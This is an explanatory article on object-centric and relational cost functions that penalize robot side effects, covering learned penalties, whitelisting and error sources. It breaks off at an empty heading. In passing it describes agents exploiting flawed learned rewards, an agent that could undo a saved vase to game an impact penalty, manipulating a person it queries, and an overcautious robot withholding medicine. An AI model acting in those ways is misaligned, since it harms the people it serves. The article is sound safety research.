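# Object-centric and relational cost functions: extending a learned penalty to new objects of a known kind

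## From penalizing pictures to penalizing harm to objects

In AI safety and robotics, an object-centric cost function is a rule that scores the harm a robot or other agent does, based on the separate objects in a scene, their kinds and their relations rather than on the camera image as a whole. It addresses the problem that people can object to only a handful of accidents, while a robot in use keeps encountering things nobody has warned it about. If an owner penalizes a robot for breaking some vases, the robot should also avoid breaking a vase it has never encountered. Whether it does depends on whether the learned penalty applies to vases or to something that merely appeared alongside them.

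### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the standard example of the problem. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands on the quickest route. The reward depends only on moving the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over and receive no penalty.

The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for and that people mind. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that a robot may detect a scratch it has left on a wall and still have no information that anyone minds.

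The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but nobody can list every other harm that would need a penalty, such as the shorted electrical sockets and damaged walls that Amodei and colleagues mention. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues link this difficulty to the frame problem, the old AI problem of how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

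Some methods do without the list. Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which discourages it from breaking a vase because nobody could put flowers in it afterward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalize an agent for changing how well it could pursue an automatically generated goal. In a grid game full of fragile bystander patterns, their method cut side effects by a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the task. Penalties like these need no examples of broken vases, but for the same reason they contain no information about which vase its owner would miss.

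The other family of methods learns the penalty. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sketched a way to learn it across many tasks, separately from any one task's reward, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

A state describes the world at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as step to the left, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probability *T(s, a, s′)* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward *R(s, a)*. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. A cost function maps a state or a change of state to a number that the agent tries to keep low, and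 a penalty is the amount the function assigns to one harm, such as breaking one vase.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, show the whole procedure on a small scale. A simulated robot crosses a grid to a goal, with vases in the way and no initial information that breaking them is bad. It asks for feedback, and a program standing in for a person supplies it in one of several forms: approving an action, correcting it, picking the safer of two, or demonstrating a safe one. Each answer becomes a label of no harm, mild harm or severe harm. A classifier extends the labels to situations on which nobody has commented, and the labels turn into penalties of 0, 5 and 10. In terms of costs, the robot then minimizes

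*C(s, a)* = *θ*₁ *C*_task*(s, a)* + *θ*₂ *P(s, a)*,

where *C*_task is the cost of doing the task, *P* is the learned penalty, and the two weights settle how much each counts. The experiments set both weights to 1 and charged 1 for each step. On those numbers a detour of up to roughly ten steps is worth taking to spare a vase on a hard floor, where breakage counts as severe, and about five for a vase on carpet.

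The penalty carries over completely to a new vase here because the classifier receives only two facts about each square: whether it holds a vase and whether it has carpet. Every vase is therefore the same input, and there is nothing left to generalize. The designers did the hard part by supplying the "vase" entry. A robot with a camera receives a grid of color values instead, so the learning process has to determine which pattern in those values the penalty goes with.

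### What a penalty learned from pixels may attach to

Suppose a household robot has broken three ceramic vases, and its owner penalized it each time. All three vases were blue and stood on the hall table in front of a white wall. The robot could infer a penalty for breaking vases, but it could also infer one for knocking blue things, bumping the hall table, or causing a commotion in front of a white wall. All four rules fit the three examples, but they differ on whether breaking a green vase in the kitchen should be penalized.

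The most relevant experiments are about goals, image labels and task rewards. None measured a penalty for side effects, so applying their results to vases is an inference, though I think a fairly safe one.

Color is the best-known case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In mazes that held only red lines and yellow gems, it consistently went to a gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and found that changing only the random seed of the training run could switch the agent from following color to following shape, since the training task did not determine which to follow. However, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that convolutional networks, a common design for processing images,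 tend to sort by shape more than by color, and its own analysis agrees. A tendency to follow shape would help with the green vase but would not help distinguish a ceramic vase from a plastic one.

A system can also learn an object's usual position instead of the object itself. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also covers CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, agents tended to run past it to the end. This failure became rarer as more training levels had the coin in random places, which suggests that training a penalty with vases in varied places would help in the same way.

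Backgrounds can also affect how a model judges an object. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested an image classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. On the group of pictures it handled worst, accuracy was 83.6 percent. Cutting out the bird and placing it on plain gray raised that to 96.0 percent, but this procedure used the true label to decide which cut-out was the bird. With an automatic choice, accuracy reached only 86.8 percent, so most of the gain depended on picking the right object.

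Learned visual rewards can also fail to pick out the right object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on the scores of reward models, networks that rate a robot's performance from camera frames and a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer. Training on one such model raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened a different drawer, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success also raised the success rate but barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. The difference arose because the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The score reflected whether a drawer opened much more than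 which drawer it was. A penalty with the same flaw would register that something fell over but barely distinguish which object it was.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with numerical inputs instead of pixels. They learned a reward for a robot that feeds a person, using more than 52,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts. The learned reward agreed with 97.6 percent of held-out comparisons, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. Nearly all the example attempts had approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the distance did. Minimizing the signed difference sends the spoon behind the person's head.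 High accuracy on held-out examples from the same setting is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward will work in a new one.

### Objects, slots, scene graphs and predicates

An ordinary network encodes an image as one long vector, in which the same numbers describe all the objects together. An object-centric representation is instead a set of vectors, one for each object. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, write it as *r(x)* = {*z*₁, …, *z*_K}, where *x* is the image. Each *z* is a slot, a vector that stores what the network treats as one object. For a picture of a vase on a table, one slot might hold the vase's color, shape and position, and another the table's. A penalty can be computed object by object because all slots share one format, so the same small function can run on each. However, slots don't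 include category labels such as "vase", so when a network learns them by object discovery, which means without labels, the categories must come from another source.

A scene graph represents objects as nodes and relations between them as edges. For example, a vase on a table is represented by a node for the vase, a node for the table, and an edge labeled "on" from the vase to the table. A predicate is a statement about one or more objects that is true or false. While the vase stands on the table, on(vase, table) is true and broken(vase) is false. If the robot knocks the vase off and it breaks, on(vase, table) becomes false and broken(vase) becomes true. A cost function can then penalize broken(*o*) becoming true for any object *o* in the category of vases, and the penalty no longer depends on the color of the wall.

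In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tried to teach a robot arm to stay away from a laptop that had a cup beside it. Some of their models received each object's type, attributes and position relative to the arm. When trained only on corrections to the arm's motion, every model placed the high cost around the spots where the laptop and the cup had first stood, and none tied it to the laptop. The researchers then gave feedback by holding the arm's motion fixed and moving the laptop. With this feedback, a model that used hand-built relations between arm and object learned a cost close to the intended one, while two graph-based models spread it too widely. The study was small and the researchers produced the feedback themselves, but it seems right to me that object-centric inputs make the correct rule available and the examples still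 have to rule out the others.

### Three kinds of transfer

"The penalty generalizes to new scenes" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another.

The robot may meet familiar objects in new numbers or combinations, such as five copies of the blue vase, or the blue vase beside the fruit bowl. The system then has to separate the objects and apply the same rule to each. The robot may also meet a new instance of a known category, such as a vase with a different glaze and a longer neck. The system then has to represent the new vase similarly enough to the old ones for the penalty to apply. Or the robot may meet a new category that shares the relevant property, such as a wine glass, and the penalty has to depend on fragility rather than on the object being a vase. The models of Ngui and colleagues had an input for "fragile", which could in principle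 extend a penalty to new categories, but people filled it in by hand.

A method that handles more copies or new arrangements of familiar objects may still fail on new instances of a known category. The clearest evidence comes from Dittadi and colleagues, who trained four slot-based methods on synthetic scenes, then either added objects or altered a single one by shifting its color, swapping in an unseen shape, or repainting it in the style of *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In both cases, the methods mostly still separated the objects. But when a second network tried to read an object's properties from its slot, it often did much worse on the altered object, while its readings of the unaltered ones hardly changed. Retraining that second network on the altered scenes brought no significant improvement, so the problem was in the slot itself. Dittadi and colleagues did not test cost functions,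 and a repainted block is only a rough stand-in for a new vase. Still, a penalty computed from such a slot would rely on a poor description of the object it is meant to protect.

### A room with six things in it

The test case throughout is an invented scene. The robot that broke three ceramic vases, and was penalized 10 for each, starts work in another room of the same house, where it has never seen any of the contents before.

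Another ceramic vase stands on the windowsill, in a color and shape the robot hasn't seen before. The owner would want it to have the same penalty as the first, about 10, without it having to break first. The plastic vase next to it may look much like the ceramic one and is also called a vase, but it bounces. She would want its penalty to be near zero, and would be irritated if the robot took a detour to avoid it.

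A crystal goblet stands on the sideboard. It is not a vase, and nobody has ever mentioned goblets to the robot, but the owner would want a penalty of at least 10 for harming it. Behind it is a plain urn that belonged to her grandmother. A similar urn would sell for less than any of the vases, but she would want its penalty to be many times theirs, for a reason no camera could detect.

Two plates are stacked on the table. She would mind if either broke, though perhaps a little less than if a vase did. The robot may lift the upper plate at any time, but she would mind if it pulled out the lower plate while the upper one was still on top. The same pull would be harmless if the lower plate stood alone.

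## How a cost is computed object by object

The simplest way to put a number on harm in that room is to price each object separately and add up the prices. If *o* stands for an object and *k* for its category, then

*C* = Σₒ *w*ₖ *h*(*o*).

Here *w*ₖ is the category's weight, the cost of destroying one of its members, and *h*(*o*) is how much the robot harmed the object, from 0 if it left the object alone to 1 if it destroyed it. If vases have a weight of 10 and plates a weight of 8, a robot that destroys one vase and two plates incurs a cost of 10 + 8 + 8 = 26, no matter how many other objects in the room are unharmed.

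### One weight for every vase

The formula has one weight per category, so all vases share a single number. The owner taught the robot that weight with three blue vases, and the weight also applies to the vase on the windowsill, provided the robot recognizes it as a vase. A sixtieth vase would add a term to the sum but no new weight to learn. The order in which the vision system lists the objects doesn't change the sum. An ordinary network that takes the whole room as one long list has neither property built in. If the vase and the plate swap places in the list, the input changes, and the network has to learn from examples that the swap is irrelevant.

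Requiring a sum limits the cost function less than one might expect. In *Deep Sets*, Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved that if the possible elements form a countable collection, every function of a set that ignores order has the form *ρ*(Σ *φ*(*x*)), where *φ* turns each element into one or more numbers and *ρ* turns their total into the answer. In the per-object cost, *φ* is weight times harm and *ρ* leaves the total unchanged. A different *ρ* could make the fifth broken plate add more to the cost than the first, which an owner might want if too few plates would then be left to serve dinner.

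*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) qualifies the result for sets of real numbers. If a set has *M* elements, a *φ* with *M* + 1 outputs is enough to represent any continuous function that ignores order, and this is about the smallest number that guarantees it. A learned *φ* with a fixed number of outputs may therefore be too small for a room with many objects. The plain weighted sum doesn't have this problem because it needs only one running total.

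Zaheer and colleagues also tested a shared rule on more items than it was trained on. They trained a network to add up at most ten handwritten digits, giving it only the correct total and not the value of each digit. An owner who names one penalty for a whole accident would be giving similar feedback. On sets of up to 50 digits, the network did much better than two standard designs that process items one after another. Its accuracy still fell, apparently because of recognition errors. With a 1 percent chance of misreading each digit, the chance of misreading at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, which is close to the observed failure rate. A slightly wrong total matters less for a cost function than for arithmetic, but errors would accumulate in the same way in a room full of objects.

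### Relational and object-oriented decision processes

The idea of writing one rule per kind of object is older than these networks. *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) described a family of environments with one template, called a relational Markov decision process. The template lists the classes of objects, the variables that describe each class, and the links that can hold between objects. It also gives each class a rule for how its members change and a reward that depends on their state. Listing the objects and their links in a particular environment is then enough to specify it.

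The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the individual objects. In the war game Freecraft, for example, the class of enemies gives a reward of 10 for each dead member, so the total is 10 times the number of dead enemies. Replacing dead enemies with broken vases and reversing the sign gives the cost function above.

Guestrin and colleagues wrote these rewards by hand and used the classes to transfer plans. Their planner used a value function, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from a given state onward. They approximated it as a sum of one term per object, with the same term for every object in a class. They computed the terms for a scenario with two peasants, two footmen and one enemy, then used them without replanning in a scenario with nine peasants and three footmen. The footmen still killed the enemy, although the number of state-action combinations had risen from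 about 10⁶ to more than 10¹³.

Results were worse on a second task. Terms computed for a battle of three against three were also enough to win at four against four, but led to a narrow loss at five against five. The researchers attributed the loss to their model leaving out the enemies' positions, which matter more as the number of units grows. A sum can include any number of objects, but a feature that is safe to ignore with three objects may matter with five.

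The method assumes that members of a class are interchangeable. Where they are not, Guestrin and colleagues split the class. They first computed a separate value for each object in some sample environments, then fitted a decision tree that used the objects' features to group those with similar values. In a simulated computer network, the tree separated servers, intermediate machines and machines at the ends of the network. These classes approximated the objects' separate values much better than a single class did, because a broken server can start a chain of failures, unlike a broken machine at the end of the network. The same procedure could separate ceramic vases from plastic ones, but only if the robot already had costs for several individual vases and a feature that recorded their material.

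Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, applied class-level rules to learning what actions do. In their object-oriented decision processes, an action's effect depends on relations such as whether a taxi is touching a wall. Once the agent has learned that it cannot drive north through one wall, it treats every other wall the same way. When the taxi's grid grew from 500 states to 7,200, the steps the agent needed to learn the task rose only from 529 to 821. A comparison method without object classes needed 1,676 steps on the smaller grid and 19,866 on the larger one, because it had to learn the effects of walls location by location. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a broader range of tasks and transferred the learned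 effects to new ones without more training.

These two studies are about predicting effects, which a robot also needs to do, since the weight its cost function gives a vase is useful only if the robot knows that a push will break it. But neither involved learning a class-level cost. Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz came closer in *Object Focused Q-learning for Autonomous Agents*. They gave each class its own reward model, which depends only on the agent and one object of that class, and defined the total reward as the sum over objects. They assumed that each object produces its own reward signal. They suggested that an agent without separate signals could work out which object had changed the score, because points in their games usually come with contact. This would be harder for a robot that backs into a shelf and hears one complaint about everything that fell. Their algorithm also cannot learn about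 interactions between two objects other than the agent, so it could not represent the stacked plates, whose cost depends on the pair.

### Adding the harms or taking the worst one

A cost function could instead count only the worst single harm, *C* = maxₒ *w*ₖ *h*(*o*). Suppose the robot has to choose between breaking one vase, at a cost of 10, and breaking two plates, at 8 each. It would break the vase if it minimized the sum, since 10 is less than 16, but the plates if it minimized the maximum, since 8 is less than 10. An owner who minds a broken plate only a little less than a broken vase would prefer the sum. The maximum also adds no cost for breaking more vases once one is sure to break, which seems to me a decisive objection to using it alone.

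One advantage of the maximum is that many trivial harms can never outweigh a serious one. Under the sum, eleven scuff marks at 1 each are worse than a broken vase, and whether that is right depends on the owner. Small false penalties also add up across a crowded room under the sum, whereas the maximum depends on a single estimate, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

I know of no experiment that compares the two rules on the cost of harm. Cobo and colleagues compared them on Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking an action and then following a given policy. In their version of the video game Space Invaders, a ship earns 100 points for each of 12 enemies it shoots and loses 1,000 if a bomb hits it. When the ship chose the action with the highest sum of Q-values across objects, it never fired. It could have only one bullet in the air,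 so firing was best for the nearest enemy but waiting was best for all the others, and the sum favored waiting. When the ship chose the action with the single highest Q-value, it ignored the bombs, because at least one enemy always had a positive Q-value and the bombs' Q-values were always negative.

The trouble came from planning for each object separately and adding the resulting Q-values. Each Q-value was correct only if the agent went on to act for that one object, which it cannot do for twelve at once. Adding up costs was not itself the problem, since Cobo and colleagues' own model adds up rewards. A robot should therefore add up the harms first and then make one plan using the total.

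Cobo and colleagues' method did better than both rules in the two games they tried. It ruled out any action that was too risky with respect to any object, using a separate learned threshold for each class, and then picked the most valuable remaining action. A similar method might suit the grandmother's urn, because its owner may prefer to put it off limits rather than assign it a penalty.

Some neural networks also take a maximum over objects, but they apply it to internal features rather than costs. Zaheer and colleagues report that a variant of their design that uses a maximum works better in some applications. In *Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take the maximum across object vectors before their agent chooses an action. Neither result shows how to total the damage when a robot breaks several things.

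### A penalty on features of the whole state

A penalty can also be computed without representing objects separately. In their vase study, Anand and Saisubramanian based penalties of 0, 5 and 10 on two features of the robot's state, vase and carpet. Their classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort a case by a series of questions and whose results are combined. Only three combinations of the two features occurred in the experiment, so the forest had to learn only the equivalent of a short table with one penalty for each combination.

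The study was mainly about how to ask for feedback efficiently. The robot starts by assuming that every action is harmless. It groups states with similar features and asks more questions about the groups where recent answers have contradicted its model most. It chooses the form of each question by weighing how much that form has taught it, how likely the person is to respond and how much effort the response takes. After each round it refits the forest, and it stops when it reaches its limit on human effort.

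Anand and Saisubramanian tested this in four simulated domains: the vases, a city robot that damages grass, a robot that pushes a box across hazard zones, and the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. For Freeway, they used existing recordings of human play and gaze instead of simulated feedback. They assumed that all feedback was accurate. Averaged over 100 trials, their method led to no more harm than the other ways of choosing questions.

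Among single forms of feedback, correcting the robot's actions needed the fewest answers, while approving or disapproving them needed many more. Avoiding harm also raised the cost of the task. In the city, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties, and 49.2 for one using the new method, though the last figure had a standard error of 13.7.

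The form of the feedback also limited which penalties the robot could learn. When the simulated person disapproved of an action without saying how bad it was, the robot recorded the harm as severe. A robot that received only such answers would learn a penalty of 10 for a vase on carpet instead of the true 5, and more such answers would not correct the error.

The table would give mixed results for the six things in the other room. The new ceramic vase gets the full penalty, like anything marked as a vase. The per-object formula gives the same numbers as the table with a weight of 10 and a harm of 1 on a hard floor or 0.5 on carpet. The plastic vase gets the same penalty as the ceramic one, because neither feature records material. The urn gets at most 10, and the goblet and the plates get no penalty.

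A per-object cost with only a weight for vases would do no better on any of these. It helps when there are several objects. If two vases stood in one square, the entry for "vase present" would still be a single yes, and the penalty for breaking both would be 10 instead of 20. One could add a feature that counts vases, but the forest would then need feedback on accidents with two vases, and later on accidents with three, whereas the sum already covers them. A related problem arises in Freeway, where states consist of the coordinates of the chicken and the cars. If each car has its own entries in the list, a forest has to learn the danger of each car separately, while a rule shared by all the cars would need to be learned only once.

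### Where the error on a new object comes from

The derivation here is my own. It splits the error in the predicted cost of destroying one new object into components that have different remedies.

A robot is rarely certain what it is looking at. Suppose its vision system gives the new object *o* a probability *P*(*j*|*o*) of belonging to each category *j*. A natural prediction of the cost is then the average of the learned weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its probability:

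*Ĉ*(*o*) = Σⱼ *P*(*j*|*o*) *w*ⱼ.

Yi and colleagues use an expression of the same form inside their agent. It has a separate small network for each category, multiplies each network's output by 1 if the object belongs to that category and by 0 if it does not, and adds the results. Replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities, and the networks with weights, gives the formula above.

Let *C*(*o*) be the true cost of destroying the object, *k* the category it really belongs to, and *m*ₖ the average true cost across that category. Then

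*C*(*o*) − *Ĉ*(*o*) = [*C*(*o*) − *m*ₖ] + [*m*ₖ − *w*ₖ] + [*w*ₖ − Σⱼ *P*(*j*|*o*) *w*ⱼ].

This always holds because *m*ₖ and *w*ₖ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The bracket with *C*(*o*) is the within-category spread, which is how far this object's cost is from the average for its kind, as when a vase is an heirloom. The middle bracket is the estimation error, the gap between the true average and the weight the robot learned from limited feedback. The remaining term is misassignment, the change in the prediction caused by placing the object wholly or partly in the wrong category, for instance because the vision system misclassified an odd shape.

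Suppose that breaking the vase on the windowsill would cost the owner 12. Breaking a vase costs 10 on average, but the robot has learned a weight of 9 for vases and 2 for cups. The new vase is squat, so the vision system gives it a 0.7 probability of being a vase and 0.3 of being a cup. The predicted cost is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, which is 5.1 too low. Of that error, 2 (12 − 10) comes from within-category spread, 1 (10 − 9) from estimation and 2.1 (9 − 6.9) from misassignment. If each step costs 1, the robot will break the vase to avoid a seven-step detour, although the owner would have wanted it to walk up to twelve extra steps.

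More feedback mainly reduces the estimation error. Suppose the robot sets its weight to the average of *n* accurate penalties for vases picked at random, and the true costs of vases have a standard deviation of *σ*. Even if the robot recognizes every vase with certainty, its expected squared error on a new one is *σ*²(1 + 1/*n*). With *σ* = 3, the typical error is about 3.5 after three vases and 3.0 after a hundred. The remaining error of 3 comes from differences among the vases, and the robot can reduce it only by dividing the category more finely or by learning something about the individual vase. Better recognition reduces only the misassignment error.

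Guestrin and colleagues proved a bound with a similar structure for their value functions. In their theorem, the error is at most the error of the best solution their method could find with one term per class, plus an amount that shrinks as the planner samples more environments. More sampling does not remove the error that comes from treating all members of a class alike. Their bound has no term for assigning an object to the wrong class, because their planner is always given each object's class.

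The three terms can also cancel, so the total error can be small even when the individual terms are large. If the vase on the windowsill were worth 7 to its owner, the prediction of 6.9 would be off by only 0.1, because a spread of −3 would offset the other two terms, 1 and 2.1. The plastic vase has a true cost of about 0, so with the same probabilities the error is −10 + 1 + 2.1 = −6.9, and the robot is too careful with it. Correcting only the misassignment would raise the predicted cost to 9 and make the robot even more careful. For the goblet, the split is undefined until someone decides which category the goblet belongs to.

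If the robot breaks several objects, the errors in their costs add up. For five vases, the errors from differences in value may partly cancel, since some vases are worth more than average and some less. But all five share the same weight, so its estimation error of 1 is counted five times and adds up to 5.

All of this assumes that the robot has detected the object. An object it has missed has no term in the sum, so its predicted cost is 0 and the error equals its true cost. For the vase on the windowsill, the error is then 12 instead of 5.1. An accurate weight for vases does not reduce this error, because the robot never applies it to the missed vase.

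## Penalizing changes in what an object is

If a cost function has one weight per category, the robot gets no penalty for harming a goblet until someone complains about a goblet. Alex Turner proposed the opposite default in *Worrying about the Vase*, a June 2018 blog post he published under the name TurnTrout. His method, whitelisting, gives the robot a list of changes it may make to objects and penalizes every other change, so the robot can avoid breaking a goblet even if nobody thought of goblets in advance.

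### From vase to shards

The robot first divides the scene into objects. For each object it keeps a probability distribution over categories, and it compares the distribution before an action with the one after. Suppose something on a shelf starts with a probability of 0.8 of being a vase, 0.1 of being shards and 0.1 of being a cup. After the robot backs into the shelf, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The action has shifted 0.7 of the probability from vase to shards. Unless that change is on the list of permitted changes, the robot receives a penalty proportional to the 0.7. If a complete change has a penalty of 10, this one has a penalty of 7.

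The penalty comes off the reward for the task. If *W* is the list, the robot maximizes

*R(s, a, s′)* − Penalty_*W*(*s, s′*),

so many reinforcement learning algorithms can use it without modification. A large enough reward can still outweigh an unlisted change.

Turner suggests showing the robot videos of acceptable behavior and adding every change of category that occurs in them to the list of permitted changes. A video of someone cooking might add egg → omelette, for example. The robot doesn't need to see examples of unacceptable changes, such as a vase being broken.

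This makes the method tolerant of uncertainty about new instances. In the weighted cost of the previous section, a squat vase with a 0.3 probability of being a cup got too low a predicted cost. Under whitelisting, the same confusion does not lower the penalty. If the vase breaks and the robot is certain it sees shards, 0.7 of the probability has moved from vase to shards and 0.3 from cup to shards. Neither change is on the list, so the robot receives the full penalty. Confusion lowers the penalty only when the wrong category has a permitted change. If the owner has shown the robot how to smash old flowerpots for drainage, and the robot gives a new vase a 0.3 probability of being a flowerpot, then breaking the vase incurs only 0.7 of the full penalty.

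The penalty also gives the right result for the plastic vase, which bounces and remains a vase. Knocking it over incurs no penalty, provided the robot can predict the bounce when it plans. The result is wrong for the grandmother's urn, because the penalty depends on how far the robot's beliefs shift and is the same for an heirloom as for the cheapest vase.

The list is directed, so permission to turn *a* into *b* does not allow turning *b* into *a*. A robot may be allowed to glue shards into a vase but not to smash vases. Some other measures of impact ignore direction. The total distance that particles move, for example, is the same whether a robot breaks a vase or prevents one from breaking. An agent with such a penalty could save a vase, collect the reward, and then break the vase to return the world to its expected course.

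The list is also transitive, so if it permits *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, it permits *a* → *c*. Otherwise a robot could turn a log into planks and the planks into a shelf without penalty, but would be penalized for turning a log directly into a shelf. One reader objected that this argument works only if the robot can take both steps, since going through *b* may be much harder than going straight to *c*. Turner agreed that the detour might take extra time or materials, but held that people who accept both steps should not reject the result. A designer can add the missing permissions with little computation.

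But closure can permit too much. If one video shows someone throwing away a cracked vase and another shows someone crushing trash, the list contains vase → trash and trash → shards, so closure lets the robot turn any vase into shards. Even without closure, one cracked vase in the trash is enough to permit throwing away every vase, because permissions, like penalties, apply to the whole category.

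### Distance to the nearest permitted change

Named categories are coarse. A list that permits slicing carrots does not cover parsnips. Turner therefore sketched a second version, which describes each object as a point *z* in a latent space, the space of vectors in which a trained network encodes what it sees. Any movement of the point is undesirable by default. Each demonstration adds a pair of points to the list, one for where the object started and one for where it ended. For an observed change from *z*₁ to *z*₂, he proposed the measure

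Dissimilarity(*z*₁, *z*₂) = min [*d*(*z*₁, *z*_start) + *d*(*z*₂, *z*_end)],

where the minimum runs over all pairs on the list and *d* is straight-line distance.

Suppose the space has two dimensions and the list holds one change, a carrot at (1, 0) becoming slices at (1, 2). A parsnip that moves from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 2) is 0.5 from the carrot at the start and 0.5 from the slices at the end, for a total distance of 1. A vase that breaks, moving from (6, 0) to (6, 4), is 5 from the carrot at the start and about 5.4 from the slices at the end, for a total of about 10.4.

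Taken literally, the formula penalizes tiny changes far too heavily. If a passing cloud makes the intact vase flicker from (6, 0) to (6, 0.1), the change also scores more than 10. Turner compares permitted changes to one-way wormholes, which suggests a repair. The formula could penalize the shortest route from *z*₁ to *z*₂, whether it runs through a wormhole or straight across. The penalty would then be 0.1 for the flicker and 4 for the broken vase, and still 1 for the parsnip.

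To protect a vase the robot has never seen, the representation has to place it far from anything the robot may change, and place whole vases far from broken ones. It doesn't have to place the new vase near other vases, so this requirement is weaker than the one for a learned weight, which carries over only if the new vase resembles the old ones. But the distances still have to reflect differences that people care about. Turner thought it reasonable to expect similar objects to lie close together in a good latent space, but was unsure whether the distances would match people's sense of difference. He also expected a rich enough space to register unknown objects, but said this would need testing. The slots that Dittadi and colleagues examined often described an altered object poorly, and a representation that describes a vase poorly could place it close to a flowerpot.

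Extending permissions raises another problem, discussed in the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*. A robot that has seen someone paint a red tile blue should probably be allowed to paint it yellow. But if permissions extend that easily, a system that controls traffic lights might infer from red → green that green → red is equally acceptable at any moment. Turner replied that one permitted paint job might lower the penalty for others without removing it. He did not see how to generalize reasonably beyond that, and was unsure how much it mattered.

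### The grid-world test

Turner tested the category version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five squares by five. He compared an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns its Q-values by trial and error, with one that also received the whitelisting penalty. The task rewarded both agents for reaching a goal square quickly and did not penalize breaking things. A program simulated an image classifier by drawing its confidence in each object's true category from a normal distribution around 0.8, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.175. The whitelisting agent used Bayesian statistics to allow for this noise.

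The ordinary agent broke more than 80 objects over the 100 levels and never failed to reach the goal. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, but it failed more levels as the noise increased, up to a maximum of 10. The noise probably made harmless moves look like changes of category.

The experiment simulated recognition, so it assumed transfer to new instances rather than testing it. Classifier confidence for every vase came from the same distribution, which favored the right category on average, so no vase was harder to recognize than another. A real classifier can be confidently wrong about an unusual vase. The comparison was also an easy one for whitelisting, since the ordinary agent had no reason to avoid breaking anything, and it does not show whether whitelisting works better than a penalty learned from complaints.

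### Two defaults for an unfamiliar object

If knocking over the crystal goblet would save three steps, a robot with weights learned from complaints breaks it, and the owner loses something she values at 10 or more. After she complains, the robot avoids breaking the next goblet. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot starts from the same default.

A whitelisting robot that receives a penalty of 10 for a complete change walks the three extra steps to avoid breaking the goblet, although nobody has ever mentioned goblets. It does not need a category for goblets, because whether it classifies the goblet as a vase or a drinking glass, its whitelist does not include turning either into shards.

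The same robot will avoid lighting a candle, opening a parcel or scraping leftovers into the trash until someone has demonstrated each action. Turner argued that an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behavior, and one reader compared the approach to the preference in computer security for listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. That defense is good for a robot that carries boxes but weaker for one whose inaction can do harm, such as a robot that will not open a package of medicine because it has never seen anyone do so.

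Which default is better depends on how often unfamiliar changes do harm. Suppose a fraction *p* of them would each cause the owner a loss of *L*, the rest are harmless, and avoiding any one of them causes a loss of *m*. The average loss per change is *pL* if they are left unpenalized and *m* if they are all avoided, so the cautious default is better when *p* is greater than *m*/*L*. If *L* is 10 and each extra step is a loss of 1, more than 30 percent of unfamiliar changes would have to be harmful to justify a three-step detour, and more than 10 percent to justify a one-step detour. If the only alternative is to abandon a task worth more than 10, the cautious default is never better.

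The two defaults also differ in how easily people discover the mistakes. An owner who finds a broken goblet will complain, but she may never learn why the robot left a parcel unopened. Turner therefore suggested that the robot look for unlisted changes that many otherwise rewarding plans require, and ask whether it may make them. He wanted it to be indifferent to the answer, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the person it asks. One reader pointed to a related method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, in which an agent has a list of features it may change and can ask about a few others. Turner granted that this method guarantees that the agent obeys the list, but objected that someone has to enumerate the features first.

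Another reader proposed a middle category of objects that the robot may handle as long as they still work. It could move a book, for example, but not leave it illegible or out of reach. Turner replied that the robot would then have to learn what each object is for, and might infer the wrong function for a new one. A simpler compromise would use learned weights for the categories people have complained about and a flat penalty for unlisted changes to everything else. The flat penalty would cover the goblet, and the learned weights could distinguish a vase from a plate.

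### When the robot redraws its categories

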